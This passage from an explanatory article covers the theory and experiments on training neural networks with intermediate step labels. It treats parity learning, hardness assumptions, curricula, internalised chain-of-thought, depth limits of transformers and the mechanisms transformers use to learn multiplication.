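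The other half of the general result is that, under certain assumptions, there are functions in P that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn from answers alone. Any such algorithm's error stays close to 50%. Gaussian elimination, which can learn parity from answers alone, does not work for these functions.

Pseudorandom functions show why this is plausible. They use a secret key to turn each input into a bit, and anyone who has the key can compute them quickly. Without the key, no efficient test can distinguish the outputs from coin flips. An efficient learner that predicted the outputs noticeably better than chance would provide such a test, so no such learner can exist. But labels on the gates reveal the computation's intermediate steps, including the effects of the key, which makes learning easy. If P equalled NP, there would be no pseudorandom functions and an efficient learner would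 exist, so proving the general gap without assumptions would also prove that P ≠ NP.

### Which assumptions still stand?

The parity result needs no unproved assumption because the bound on the gradient is a theorem, but the general result does need one. Several assumptions about hard problems were disproved or weakened in the autumn of 2026.

Wies and colleagues offer two routes to it. One goes through cryptography and needs pseudorandom functions to exist. The other uses a result by Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz (2016), which assumes that no polynomial-time algorithm can certify that random k-SAT formulas have no solution. (A k-SAT formula is a list of conditions on true-or-false variables, each involving k of them.)

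The second assumption looks the more exposed, since AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic found faster algorithms for exactly this kind of problem in October. As Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) on the blog Computational Complexity, OpenAI's algorithm solves k-SAT with $n$ variables in time

$$2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$$

up to a polynomial factor. Anthropic's own paper, *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), also gives an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than $n$. These refute the exponential time hypothesis, which said that 3-SAT needs time $2^{cn}$ for some positive constant $c$. But the new running times are still far above polynomial. An assumption that there is no *polynomial-time* algorithm survives, so the learning result based on it does too.

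The cryptographic results need more care because in November, Anthropic shared a quantum algorithm that attacks problems on certain lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions that are the basis of much new cryptography. It runs in quasi-polynomial time, which is only slightly worse than polynomial. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, the attack would currently need far more computation than earlier ones to break the standards in use. But hardness assumptions in learning theory concern how running time grows, so they can fail long before anyone can run the attack.

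The attack does not affect the learning results, because it exploits extra algebraic structure that only some lattices have. CIRG reports that Anthropic found no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, and no better classical attack on mainstream systems of either type. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, likewise describes the general problems as "apparently still standing". Joshi and colleagues base some of their hardness results on these general, unstructured lattice problems. They assume that even subexponential quantum algorithms cannot solve them, which would be easier to refute than an assumption that rules out only polynomial-time algorithms. They can instead assume that certain very simple pseudorandom generators proposed by Goldreich exist.

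In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) reported weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and more may follow. The companies did not name the systems, but they said that the American post-quantum standards are unaffected. Breaking particular systems doesn't refute the assumption that Wies and colleagues need, because pseudorandom functions can be built from any one-way function (one that is easy to compute but hard to reverse). Refuting it would take an attack that works on every candidate one-way function.

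### Fewer examples or less computation?

Hints can reduce the number of examples a learner needs or the computation needed to find a rule that fits those examples. These two benefits are easy to confuse, but we can count both the examples and the computation for the 100-bit parity task.

A wrong candidate matches each label with probability one half, so each additional string eliminates about half of the remaining wrong candidates. The table gives the number of strings needed to reduce the chance that any wrong candidate survives to about 0.5%.

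| | One labelled pair | Hidden set of 50, answers only |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 4,950 | about 10²⁹ |
| Random strings needed to identify it | 20 | 104 |
| Typical gradient signal, at most | 0.014 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

The number of strings differs by a factor of five, while the number of candidates differs by a factor of about 10²⁵. In principle, a hundred or so answers contain enough information to identify the hidden set, but gradient descent lacks a practical way to extract it.

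On other tasks, labels for the steps can save a lot of data as well. Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, study a learner that has to discover a rule for producing the next symbol of a string. The rule runs $T$ times, each time adding a symbol to the end, and the last symbol is the answer. They prove that if the training examples show every step, the number of examples needed does not depend on $T$ at all. It is at most

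$$\frac{c}{\epsilon}\left(\log\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \log\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

where $c$ depends on the set of rules under consideration. The theorem requires this set to have a finite VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible it is. Earlier work had allowed for a slow, logarithmic increase with $T$.

With answers alone, the number of examples needed can grow in proportion to $T$ but no faster, and Hanneke and colleagues show that almost any rate between constant and linear occurs for some set of rules. In one of their constructions, which gives the linear case, each rule has its own secret sequence of bits. Given a string that is the start of this sequence, the rule outputs the next bit, and given anything else it outputs 0. Suppose the secret sequence starts with $T$ zeros, and the prompts are strings of one to $T$ zeros. The answers after $T$ steps are then $T$ different bits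 of the secret sequence. Knowing some of these bits doesn't help predict the rest, so a learner needs to see most of them. But the written steps for the longest prompt include all $T$ bits, so that single example with its steps gives the learner the same information as all $T$ answers.

This setting is narrower than the circuits of Wies and colleagues in one respect. The same rule produces every step, so each step is another example of that rule. The gates in a circuit may all be different, in which case seeing more of them doesn't help a network learn any particular one.

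For one class of simple rules, seeing the intermediate steps can save much more computation than data. Each rule takes a weighted sum of the last $d$ bits and outputs 1 if the total reaches a threshold. Hanneke and colleagues prove that, with the steps visible, a number of examples proportional to $d$ is enough for a given accuracy. Joshi and colleagues note that about $d^2$ examples are enough with answers alone, however long the chain. For $d = 100$, the bounds differ by a factor of about 100, which is manageable. But if the cryptographic assumptions hold, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn these rules in general from answers alone, even though the examples contain enough information.

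These counts concern the best possible learner, and a particular training method may need far more data. Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026), in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, analyse an idealised transformer that fits its training data while keeping its weights small and its loss "flat", meaning that small changes to the weights barely affect it. Their upper bound on its error for parity grows linearly with the length of the string if the model writes out its steps, and exponentially if it doesn't. An upper bound can be far above the true error, and this one depends on an assumption about which solutions training finds. On one easier task, their fully mathematical bound needed about two billion examples to give a meaningful limit on the error, while a version that used some measurements needed 8,192. The parity result therefore suggests that such a transformer needs exponentially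 many examples without written steps, but it's weaker evidence than a proof.

### Steps from several teachers

All the positive results so far assume that the steps come from a single procedure, but real training data can mix several. Joshi and colleagues give the example of MathInstruct, a collection of mathematics problems with solutions from thirteen sources, in which some solutions are explanations in ordinary language and others are executable programs. They ask what happens when several teachers give the same correct answers by different correct steps.

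Two teachers can be enough to make learning hard again, even if the learner knows who wrote each solution. The learner can train one model on each teacher's examples, and each model will work well on the kind of question its teacher answered. Given a new question, the learner can be fairly sure that one of the two models' solutions is right, but it may have no efficient way to tell which.

In the proof, both teachers can compute every answer. The first teacher's steps are trivial on questions where the answer is 0, meaning that anyone who knows the answer could have written them down. The second teacher's steps are trivial where the answer is 1. If the first teacher contributes solutions only to questions with the answer 0, and the second only to those with the answer 1, every example comes with correct steps, but the steps add nothing to the answer, so the learner is in effect training on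 answers alone.

Mixing the teachers at random avoids this bias, but learning can still be hard if the solutions aren't labeled by teacher. Joshi and colleagues prove that it can remain hard with any polynomial number of examples when the number of teachers grows slowly with the size of the problem. The task becomes easy if someone picks out a small subset written by one teacher. Joshi and colleagues conjecture that two teachers are enough for this result too.

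These are worst cases, and nobody has shown that MathInstruct behaves like them. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that critics often call such hardness results remote from practice. They also show that if the learner can choose questions in rounds and get all the solutions in a round from one teacher, it can combine what it learns in each round into an accurate predictor, even if the teacher changes every round. The number of solutions it needs per round doesn't depend on how accurate the final predictor has to be. The learner needs a teacher to follow a consistent procedure over a well-chosen set of questions, and correct individual steps don't guarantee that.

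### When correct steps give the answer away

A single teacher with a consistent procedure can also fail, as Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) showed in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*. Their path-star task uses a graph with a central node and several arms, each a chain of nodes. A model receives the connections in random order, the central node, and a goal at the end of one arm, and has to write out the path from the centre to the goal.

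The only difficult decision is which arm to take. From the centre, nothing distinguishes the first node of the correct arm from the first nodes of the other arms, so the model has to trace the connections to the goal before it writes anything. After that, it only has to look up the next node at each step.

Teacher forcing undermines the training signal here. When the model predicts the third node, it is given the correct second node, so it can look up the connection without considering the goal. The model quickly learns this shortcut on all the later steps. Their loss falls close to zero, and they provide almost no further training signal. Only the first step still requires planning, and it has no intermediate labels. In Bachmann and Nagarajan's experiments, models trained this way chose the correct arm of a new graph no more often than chance, which is 20% with five arms.

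This is consistent with both the lemma and the theorem of Wies and colleagues. If the first step is wrong 80% of the time, the step errors sum to at least 80%, so the lemma guarantees very little. The theorem doesn't apply, because it requires every step to depend on only a few earlier symbols. The first step on the path depends on a whole chain of connections, so the hard part of the computation is still a single step.

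Bachmann and Nagarajan found that reversing the path made the task easy. There is only one way to go from the goal, so the model can look up each step and reach the right arm without planning. The reversed path has the same nodes as the original, so the labels contain no extra information. Hiding the correct earlier steps during training, which makes the shortcut impossible, also let models solve some of the graphs in the original order.

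Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, argues that models fail at the graph-search task because they get too much supervision, with the easy later steps using up the training signal that should have taught the model to search. He shows that several changes to training let ordinary language models solve the task. He also argues that the task is hard because it is so minimal. It has only one real choice, so there are no smaller choices for the model to learn first.

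## Can easier tasks come first, and can the steps be taken away later?

If a task is hard because there is nothing smaller for the network to learn first, a designer can try to supply something smaller. A curriculum does this by ordering the training examples, usually from easy to hard. The only labels it needs are the answers.

Bengio, Louradour and colleagues named the idea in *Curriculum Learning* (2009). In one of their experiments, a network had to tell rectangles, ellipses and triangles apart. It did better on new images if it spent the first half of its training on squares, circles and equilateral triangles, which vary less. They suggest that easy examples give gradient descent a smoother problem with fewer places to get stuck, so the weights are close to a good solution when training moves on to the hard examples.

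Parity shows why it can help to train on easier examples first. In the 100-bit task with 50 hidden positions, a string with a single 1 has an odd answer exactly when that 1 is in a hidden position, so the 100 strings of this kind reveal all the hidden positions. Random strings contain about fifty 1s each and give gradient descent almost no signal. *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs* (Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi, 2023) proves a theorem based on this difference, using data that mixes strings that are mostly one symbol with ordinary random strings. Under certain conditions, a small network learns the parity if it trains on the lopsided strings first, while even a larger fully connected network needs more updates to learn it from the shuffled mixture.

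Ordinary data rarely contains examples that show the solution one piece at a time. Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2021), in *When Do Curricula Work?*, trained image classifiers on thousands of orderings, including easy first, hard first and random. On standard datasets, random orderings did as well as the others, so any benefit seemed to come from gradually enlarging the training set rather than from the order. Putting easy examples first did help when training time was short or many labels were wrong.

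For language models, part of the trouble may be how curricula interact with the rest of training. Luo and colleagues (2025), in *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*, trained models on text sorted from low to high quality. This order clearly beat random order when the size of the weight updates stayed constant. But developers usually shrink the updates towards the end of training, so the best text has the least effect. When the updates shrank in this way, most of the advantage disappeared.

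A curriculum can also affect how a network solves its task. Hocker, Constantinople and Savin (2025) trained recurrent networks on a task that rats had already done, in which an animal learns how much water is on offer and then decides how long to wait for it. The typical offer changes from time to time without warning, and rats give up sooner on the same offer when recent ones have been generous. Networks first trained on simple subtasks learned the full task more easily. Like the rats, and unlike networks with conventional pretraining, they inferred over many trials what the typical offer currently was. The study also found that the early tasks had led to slow dynamics in the networks' activity, which can carry information from one trial to the next.

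### Removing written steps

A curriculum can also start with a lot of help and gradually remove it. Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) first train a language model to write out its steps, then delete the steps from the training text a few at a time until only the question and answer remain. This method, called implicit chain-of-thought training, is best known for teaching models to multiply long numbers without written working. On a parity task with four hidden bits, the model would first train on the string followed by the running parity after each hidden bit. Later training text would drop the running parities one at a time, starting with the first, until the model had to go straight from the string to the answer.

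*Learning through Internalization* (Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) strictly defines what it means for a network to internalise a procedure. On every possible input, one pass through the network's new weights must give the same answer as its old weights gave after writing out all the steps.

They tested the method mainly on counters that work like a clock with *n* hours. The network gets a starting position and a list of 15, 20 or 25 numbers to add, and must give the final position. They trained four-layer transformers from 30 random initializations in each setting. Training on answers alone failed, while training with written steps worked. After the steps were removed, many networks still gave the right answer on over 95% of new inputs, and most of the others were at chance. Some networks succeeded with only one layer.

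A one-layer network can't do 25 additions one after another, so these networks must get the answer another way. Tsilivis and colleagues found that, for a fixed number of weights, wider networks internalised the steps more often than deeper ones, and networks with 25 layers did poorly. This suggests that the networks combine many inputs at once rather than giving each step its own layer.

Networks internalised addition less often on clocks with a prime number of hours (11 or 13) than on clocks with 14, 15 or 16. Tsilivis and colleagues suggest that the latter were easier because they split into smaller clocks. For example, 11 on a 12-hour clock is 2 on a 3-hour clock and 3 on a 4-hour clock, and those two positions together determine the original one. They prove that a transformer can use this to represent a 12-hour clock with a layer width that scales with the sum of the smaller clocks' sizes,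 3 + 4, whereas an 11-hour clock doesn't split. But a 16-hour clock doesn't split this way either, because 16 is a power of a single prime, so the theorem doesn't explain why it was easier than a 13-hour clock.

### Worse on unfamiliar inputs

Tsilivis and colleagues also tested the networks on lists whose totals were skewed towards particular values. Networks that wrote their steps did almost as well on these as on ordinary lists. As the steps disappeared from training, accuracy on the skewed lists fell, even in runs where accuracy on ordinary lists ended near 100%. Extra layers helped on the two-hour clock, but the weakness persisted on the three-hour and five-hour clocks.

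By their strict definition, these networks had not internalised the procedure. The written steps had taught the networks a rule that works on any list. Deleting the steps led them to replace it with a rule that works mainly on the kind of list they trained on. A designer who tests only on familiar inputs would see the same high accuracy before and after the deletion, and could easily conclude that the network was still using the same rule.

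The steps may not have to be removed in order. In another experiment, Tsilivis and colleagues trained a plain network to compute the parity of 12 hidden bits of a 25-bit string, with 11 running parities as extra inputs. They flipped 10% of the training answers, which is enough to defeat Gaussian elimination. The network failed when all the extra inputs were zero from the start. It succeeded when the researchers set them to zero one after another, and also when examples from every stage were mixed at random throughout training. A similar mixture worked for transformers on the clock task, provided that each example indicated how long the answer should be. The same transformer could then answer directly or write out its steps. In these cases, including partly worked examples in the training data mattered more than presenting them in a particular order.

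### A proof with one layer

Two theorems from 2026 show that a transformer can learn parity through this kind of training and then answer in one pass. Both greatly simplify the network, but in different ways.

Tsilivis and colleagues use a single layer. If $a_j$ is the symbol at position $j$, the output at position $i$ is

$$\sigma\Big(\sum_{j \le i} W_{ij}\,a_j\Big)$$

where training adjusts only the weights $W$. The function $\sigma$ is fixed. It is 0 at every even whole number and 1 at every odd one, with straight lines in between. If the weights are 1 on the hidden positions and 0 elsewhere, the sum counts the hidden 1s and $\sigma$ turns the count into the parity.

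The written steps are the running parities. In the first stage, the network sees all of them and has to output the first one, which is the first hidden bit, at the end of the input string. When that step disappears, the network has to output the parity of the first two hidden bits at the same place. It already has a weight on one of them, so it only has to find the other. Each stage adds one position. With 100 bits, the network searches at most 100 positions per stage instead of 10²⁹ possible sets.

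For strings of $d$ bits, the number of training strings the theorem requires per stage grows slightly faster than $d^3$, so doubling the length requires a little over eight times as many. The number of updates per stage grows in proportion to $d$, and there are as many stages as hidden bits. With high probability, the trained network is right on every possible string, including kinds that are rare in training.

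The guarantee is stronger than the results on the clock tasks, and Tsilivis and colleagues think this is mainly because $\sigma$ is fixed. The network in the theorem can already tell odd totals from even ones and has to learn only which positions to count, while a real transformer has to learn both. The proof also uses linear attention, which doesn't turn attention scores into proportions as usual, and the scores depend only on position. The weights are rounded to whole numbers after each stage, although training worked without rounding in their experiments.

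### A proof with more layers

Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use more layers in *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*. Their written steps form the tree of pair parities described earlier, and each stage removes a whole level of the tree. For 16 hidden bits, this takes four stages, compared with 15 when removing one step at a time. The network has one layer per level, so $k$ hidden bits need $\log_2 k$ layers.

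The deleted steps leave blank positions in the text, and the network uses these to hold intermediate results. Bits are written as 1 and −1. For each pair, the attention layer has to find the right two earlier positions and average their values. The average is 1 or −1 if the bits match, and 0 if they differ. A fixed function then maps 1 and −1 to 1, and 0 to −1, which is the parity of the pair in this notation. One layer processes all the pairs at one level at once, and the next layer works on the results.

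Huang and colleagues prove that one gradient update per stage is enough, with slightly more than $n^2$ fresh strings for each update, where $n$ is the length of a string. They assume that the number of hidden bits is a power of two and grows in proportion to $n$. They round the attention weights to whole numbers after every update because errors could easily build up from layer to layer. Later stages change a finished layer's weights so little that rounding cancels the changes.

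Much of the solution is built into the model. Preset gates determine which level of the tree each layer works on, and a mask lets each blank position read only from lower levels. Gradient descent still has to find the two inputs to each pair, including which of the original bits matter. In a test with strings of 30 bits, 16 of which were hidden, a four-layer version reached 100% accuracy. The error jumped each time a level disappeared, then quickly fell again. At the end, each layer's attention was concentrated on the correct two positions for every pair at its level.

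The networks in the two proofs do different calculations. The network of Huang and colleagues still computes the parity of every pair, now in its hidden activations. The final network of Tsilivis and colleagues adds up the hidden bits and checks once whether the total is odd, without using the running parities it learned to write. Both results follow from the architecture, since the second network's single layer cannot store intermediate results, while the first network's preset gates reserve a place for each one. So when a network is trained on certain steps that are later removed, we can't infer much from that training about whether it still carries them out.

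### Putting the labels on hidden steps

An alternative is to keep the labels and apply them to hidden activations. *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (Fan, Svete and Lee, 2026) does this with LOTUS, a form of latent reasoning, in which a language model works through a problem in its activations before it writes an answer.

They put 150 blank positions between the question and the answer, in six blocks of 25, one for each step of a written solution. The model processes all of these positions together, feeds the results back into its first layer, and repeats this for six rounds. After the last round, training applies the layer that normally turns activations into words to every blank position and scores whether the output is the right piece of the written solution. The loss combines this score with the error on the answer, as in the parity example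 at the start. After training, the model never converts the hidden steps into words.

Fan and colleagues trained models of three sizes on school-level arithmetic word problems. The table gives results for the largest, a 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, on the test questions of the GSM8K benchmark. Thinking time includes only the time between reading the question and starting the answer.

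| Method | Accuracy | Thinking time |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only, no steps | 38.3% | – |
| Best earlier latent method in the comparison | 62.3% | 163 ms |
| Loop and blank positions, no step labels | 63.3% | – |
| Loop and blank positions, with step labels | 70.0% | 133 ms |
| Written steps | 71.5% | 339 ms |

The step labels added 6.7 percentage points, but most of the improvement over answering directly came from the extra positions and repeated processing. When the written solutions were full sentences instead of short expressions, the looped model again nearly matched written reasoning (68.1% against 68.4%), and its reasoning ran almost seven times faster.

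Models trained with two rounds got 14.6% right, well below the model that used no steps at all, while models trained with four got 52.6%. Accuracy was also lower, at 49.7%, when each hidden step had one blank position instead of 25.

When a problem has several valid solutions, scoring every position separately could produce hidden steps that mix pieces of different solutions. Fan and colleagues argue that the error on the answer prevents this, because the model computes all the positions together and an incoherent mixture is less likely to lead to a correct answer.

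The hidden steps are fairly easy to read. On test questions, the model's top-ranked word or symbol matched the reference solution at 70.9% of the labelled positions, and the reference word or symbol was among the top five at 85.8%. Numbers from other valid solutions also ranked well above random numbers, which suggests that the activations represent more than a single memorised route. But training had pushed the activations to be readable in this way, so these results show that the steps can be decoded without showing that the model causally uses them. The higher accuracy with step labels shows that the labels helped training, but the answer could still depend on something other than the decoded steps.

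### What a fixed number of layers can't do

Some tasks need steps that no training can remove. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, start from the fact that a transformer has a fixed number of layers. A longer input gives each layer more to process in parallel but doesn't add layers, so the network can do only a limited number of operations in sequence in one pass. When a model writes a word and reads it back, it gets another pass, so written steps let the amount of sequential work grow with the problem.

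He et al. define a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that any circuit of fixed depth and polynomial size can reach. The circuit's gates can take majority votes over many inputs, which lets them count. A transformer that runs a fixed number of times is equivalent to such a circuit, so its accuracy can't exceed the ceiling however it was trained. Parity has a ceiling of 100% because a circuit can count the 1s in parallel, which is why the written steps can be taken away.

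Their main example of a task with a low ceiling is combining a series of rearrangements. Five cups in a row can be rearranged in 60 ways that amount to an even number of swaps, a set mathematicians call A5. The input is a list of $n$ of these rearrangements, and the answer is the single one that has the same effect as doing them all in order. Guessing is right one time in 60, about 1.7%. If a standard conjecture is true, no circuit of fixed depth can do noticeably better than that as the list gets longer.

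The conjecture, TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, says that circuits whose depth grows slowly with the input can solve some problems that circuits of fixed depth can't. A5 is a natural candidate for such a problem. A circuit can solve it by combining neighbouring rearrangements in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, but each doubling of the list adds another layer. If the conjecture were false, a circuit of fixed depth could solve the task completely. The conjecture is not among the 40 groups of theoretical computer science results in the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of work by an unreleased OpenAI model up to 7 October.

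### Dense labels on A5 and parity

To see how far labels could help, He and colleagues trained small transformers to give the combined rearrangement at every position in the list, not just at the end. The network had a label for every intermediate result, but it wrote nothing down and had to compute the final answer in one pass. Accuracy collapsed at a length of 16 with two layers and at 64 with four. With eight layers, the network was still right 88.6% of the time at a length of 64.

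They also measured how far into a list each network could keep track. Networks with two layers tracked about 8 rearrangements, those with four tracked about 30, and those with eight tracked about 110. These limits stayed about the same on longer lists. Networks that wrote down every intermediate result were right every time at lengths up to 128.

On parity, labels at every position usually worked. Every bit in the string counted, although the network was not given this information in advance. In 15 of 18 runs, networks trained with these labels got at least 99.7% of new strings right, and the other three runs stayed at 50%. Networks trained on the answer alone reached 66% on strings of 8 bits and were at chance on anything longer. The labels made parity learnable in one pass because a suitable one-pass solution exists, whereas none exists for long A5 lists.

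But the collapse on A5 is weaker evidence for the ceiling than it looks. He and colleagues ran the same test on A4×Z5, another set of 60 operations, which has a ceiling of 100%. At a length of 128, networks with labels at every position were right only a quarter of the time. They had worked out everything that depends on counts alone, which narrowed the answer to four possibilities, and guessed among those. So a network's accuracy can fall far below the ceiling, and the experiments alone can't distinguish an impossible task from one that training didn't solve. Only the theorem rules out a better training method for A5. It doesn't predict the length at which a particular network fails, since it concerns what happens as lists grow without limit.

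The same experiments include a curriculum that didn't work. When all 120 rearrangements of five cups are allowed, a useful first step is to work out whether the total number of swaps is odd or even. He and colleagues trained networks on this easier question before the full problem, but their accuracy on it stayed at chance (48% to 52%), so it could not prepare them for the full task. The easier question is itself a parity problem, which the networks could not learn from answers alone, though networks given labels at every position often did learn it.

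### Erasing the steps

The ceiling also limits a model's accuracy if someone deletes its reasoning just before it answers. He and colleagues prove that if the replacement doesn't depend on what the model wrote, accuracy can't stay above the ceiling. When they replaced the written steps of their small A5 networks with filler, random symbols or a fixed template, accuracy fell from 100% to between 1.5% and 1.9%. Networks trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers still relied on their steps, and were right 71% to 80% of the time with them and at chance without them.

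A related theorem concerns shortening the steps. Suppose a circuit of fixed depth could write steps that closely resemble the model's own. The model's accuracy could then exceed the ceiling by no more than

$$\eta = \text{the average distance between the two distributions of written steps}$$

where the distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with nothing in common. If the imitation is perfect, $\eta$ is 0 and the model can't beat the ceiling. A fixed number of steps is easy to imitate in this sense, so nobody can compress the reasoning for a task like A5 into, say, ten steps for lists of every length.

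In the experiments, networks trained to write only every second intermediate result stayed at chance, as did all those that wrote fewer. The theorem doesn't rule out writing half the results, because that number still grows with the length of the list, so this looks like another failure of training.

He and colleagues then gave the A5 task to Qwen3 models in words, as a series of rotations of an object. The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, was right 62% of the time on lists of four rotations and 29% on lists of eight. With filler in place of its reasoning, it was near chance. But the same thing happened on two sets of operations with a ceiling of 100%, where He and colleagues had expected almost no loss. One of these sets is addition on a 60-hour clock. A drop after erasing the written steps shows that a model relied on them, but another model might be able to do the task without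 them.

This matters for ordinary mathematics problems, whose ceilings are unknown. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, erasing the reasoning of four open models lowered their accuracy by 52 to 60 percentage points, to between 13% and 33%. On the 2024 problems from AIME, a harder contest, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell by 82 points. The models had to answer immediately after the erasure and could not reason again.

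Part of that drop comes from losing the place where the answer was written. When He and colleagues kept only the first half of Qwen3-32B's reasoning on AIME, the model solved 33.3% of the problems, and the kept half already contained the correct answer for 38.3%. Shuffling the order of the sentences changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points on any model and benchmark, presumably because the sentence that stated the answer was still intact. Shuffling individual words and symbols hurt accuracy about as much as erasing everything. The final pass seems to do little more than find the answer. This is consistent with another of their theorems, that a fixed-depth circuit can read the answer off the finished reasoning at least as accurately as the model does.

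Keeping the steps inside the network doesn't avoid the depth limit. A hidden step can pass on much more information than a written word, but a fixed number of hidden steps still has a fixed total depth. The looped model of Fan and colleagues runs six rounds on every question, which is enough for GSM8K, where 99% of the solutions have at most six steps. On A5, six rounds would fail on long enough lists, even if every hidden step had been trained with a correct label, and the model would need more rounds as the lists grew.

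## What changes inside the network, and was the target necessary?

The depth limit concerns inputs that keep growing. Multiplying two four-digit numbers has a fixed size, and a two-layer transformer can do it in one pass. But when such a network trains on answers alone, it gets almost every product wrong. Researchers have trained it with and without intermediate targets and examined the internals of the trained networks.

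### The running sum

Number the digits of each factor from the right, starting at 0, so that 47 has $a_0 = 7$ and $a_1 = 4$. In long multiplication, the product of $a_i$ and $b_j$ belongs in column $i+j$ of the answer. The products in column $k$ add up to

$$s_k = \sum_{i+j=k} a_i b_j$$

The column also receives a carry, $r_{k-1}$, from the column to its right. The running sum is the total of the two:

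$$\hat c_k = s_k + r_{k-1}$$

Its last digit is the answer's digit in that column, $c_k = \hat c_k \bmod 10$. The rest is the carry into the next column, $r_k = \lfloor \hat c_k / 10 \rfloor$. For 47 × 86, the calculation goes like this:

| Column | Products | $s_k$ | Carry in | $\hat c_k$ | Digit | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7×6 | 42 | 0 | 42 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 7×8 + 4×6 | 80 | 4 | 84 | 4 | 8 |
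| 2 | 4×8 | 32 | 8 | 40 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | none | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

Reading the digits from the bottom up gives 4042.

With four-digit factors, the middle columns are the hardest. Column 3 has four products, and the carry into it depends on six more from the columns to its right. The running sum $\hat c_2$ condenses those six into a single number, and nothing else from the earlier columns matters for column 3, so the running sum is a natural intermediate target.

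### One network, three kinds of training

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained small transformers on 80,800 products, written with the units digit first. Each network had two layers with four attention heads per layer. (An attention head is a part of a transformer that selects, at each position in the text, which earlier positions to take information from.)

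The network trained on answers alone got less than 1% of new products entirely right. It got about 81% of individual digits right, but was no better after 60 passes through the data than after 13. A network with 12 layers did just as badly. With implicit chain-of-thought training, which gradually removes the written steps, the two-layer network got all 1,000 test products right.

A third network never saw any written steps. Bai and colleagues attached an extra linear output to each of two attention heads in the second layer. At the position where the network predicts $c_k$, these outputs had to predict $\hat c_k$. If $z_k^h$ is the prediction from head $h$, the total loss was

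$$L = L_{\text{answer}} + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{2}\sum_{h=1}^{2} \frac{1}{8}\sum_{k=0}^{7} \left(z_k^h - \hat c_k\right)^2$$

This network reached 99% accuracy.

The network trained on answers alone learned the two rightmost digits and the leftmost one almost at once, and eventually learned $c_2$. The loss on $c_3$ to $c_6$ then stopped falling, even though the gradient now came only from those four digits. With the auxiliary loss, the network also learned the outer digits first, but it then learned the inner ones, moving inwards and finishing with $c_5$.

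### What the successful networks do

Bai and colleagues compared the successful network, trained with implicit chain of thought, to the one trained on answers alone. They changed one digit of a factor at a time and measured how the output scores changed. The middle digits of the answer responded to the digits they should depend on in the successful network but not in the other. A linear probe also read $\hat c_k$ much more accurately from the successful network.

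The successful network divides the work between its layers. In the first layer, a head typically takes information from just two digits, one from each factor, and stores it at the current position. In the second layer, when the network is about to write a digit of the answer, its heads retrieve the digit pairs needed for that column. For $c_2$, these are $a_2b_0$, $a_1b_1$ and $a_0b_2$. The heads read the first pair from the position of $b_0$ and the other two from the position of $b_2$. They also read from positions that hold the pairs needed for the carry. Because a first-layer head outputs a weighted average of the codes for its two digits, which identifies the pair but does not multiply it, other parts of the network have to do the multiplication.

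The network represents each digit $n$ with a Fourier code, a combination of waves such as $\cos(2\pi n/10)$, $\cos(2\pi n/5)$ and $(-1)^n$. Plotted in three dimensions, the final hidden states form a pentagonal prism, with the even digits on one pentagon and the odd digits on the other. Waves suit this task because they repeat, as the last digit of a growing sum does. The network trained on answers alone showed no obvious pattern.

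Six of these waves account for 84% of the variation in the codes for the input digits and 99% in the final hidden states. Six waves would account for about 56% of the variation in ten random values, so the 84% is less impressive than it looks, but the 99% is hard to explain by chance.

None of these tests changes $\hat c_k$ inside the network, so they show that $\hat c_k$ can be decoded but not that the network causally uses it. The network doesn't seem to simply carry out the written procedure internally. That procedure multiplied one whole factor by each digit of the other and added up the rows, while the network gathers digit pairs column by column.

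The network with the auxiliary loss has similar attention patterns in its first layer, again with heads that attend to pairs of digits. But its second layer contains a head that attends to all the digits relevant to $c_k$ at once. Bai and colleagues describe the two mechanisms as similar but not necessarily identical. For this network, the comparison uses only attention patterns, which show where information comes from but not what the network does with it.

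### A space instead of a target

Putting spaces between the digits can also make multiplication learnable. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026) trained a six-layer transformer on a million four-digit products, with the answer as the only target. Without spaces, it got 1% of new products right. With a space between neighbouring digits, so that 47 becomes 0 0 4 7, three runs got 89%, 80% and 78% right.

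A transformer predicts each symbol from the hidden state at the position before it. Without spaces, that position usually contains the previous digit, so the same hidden state has to represent that digit and predict the next one. A space has no value to represent, so its hidden state has more room for the prediction. Satariyan and colleagues think this is why spaces help, but they haven't tested it. Spaces also give the network more positions to compute in, and they may help it line up the columns.

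The hidden state at the space before a digit encodes the carry into that column as an angle on a ring. To test whether the network uses this encoding, Satariyan and colleagues patched activations between products with different carries. In over 90% of cases, the two products had the same column total $s_k$. Suppose $s_3$ is 97 in both products and the carry is 10 in the target and 5 in the source. The running sum is then 107 in the target, which gives the digit 7, and 102 in the source, which gives the digit 2. If the network uses the carry at that space, copying the hidden state from source to target should change the target's digit from 7 to 2.

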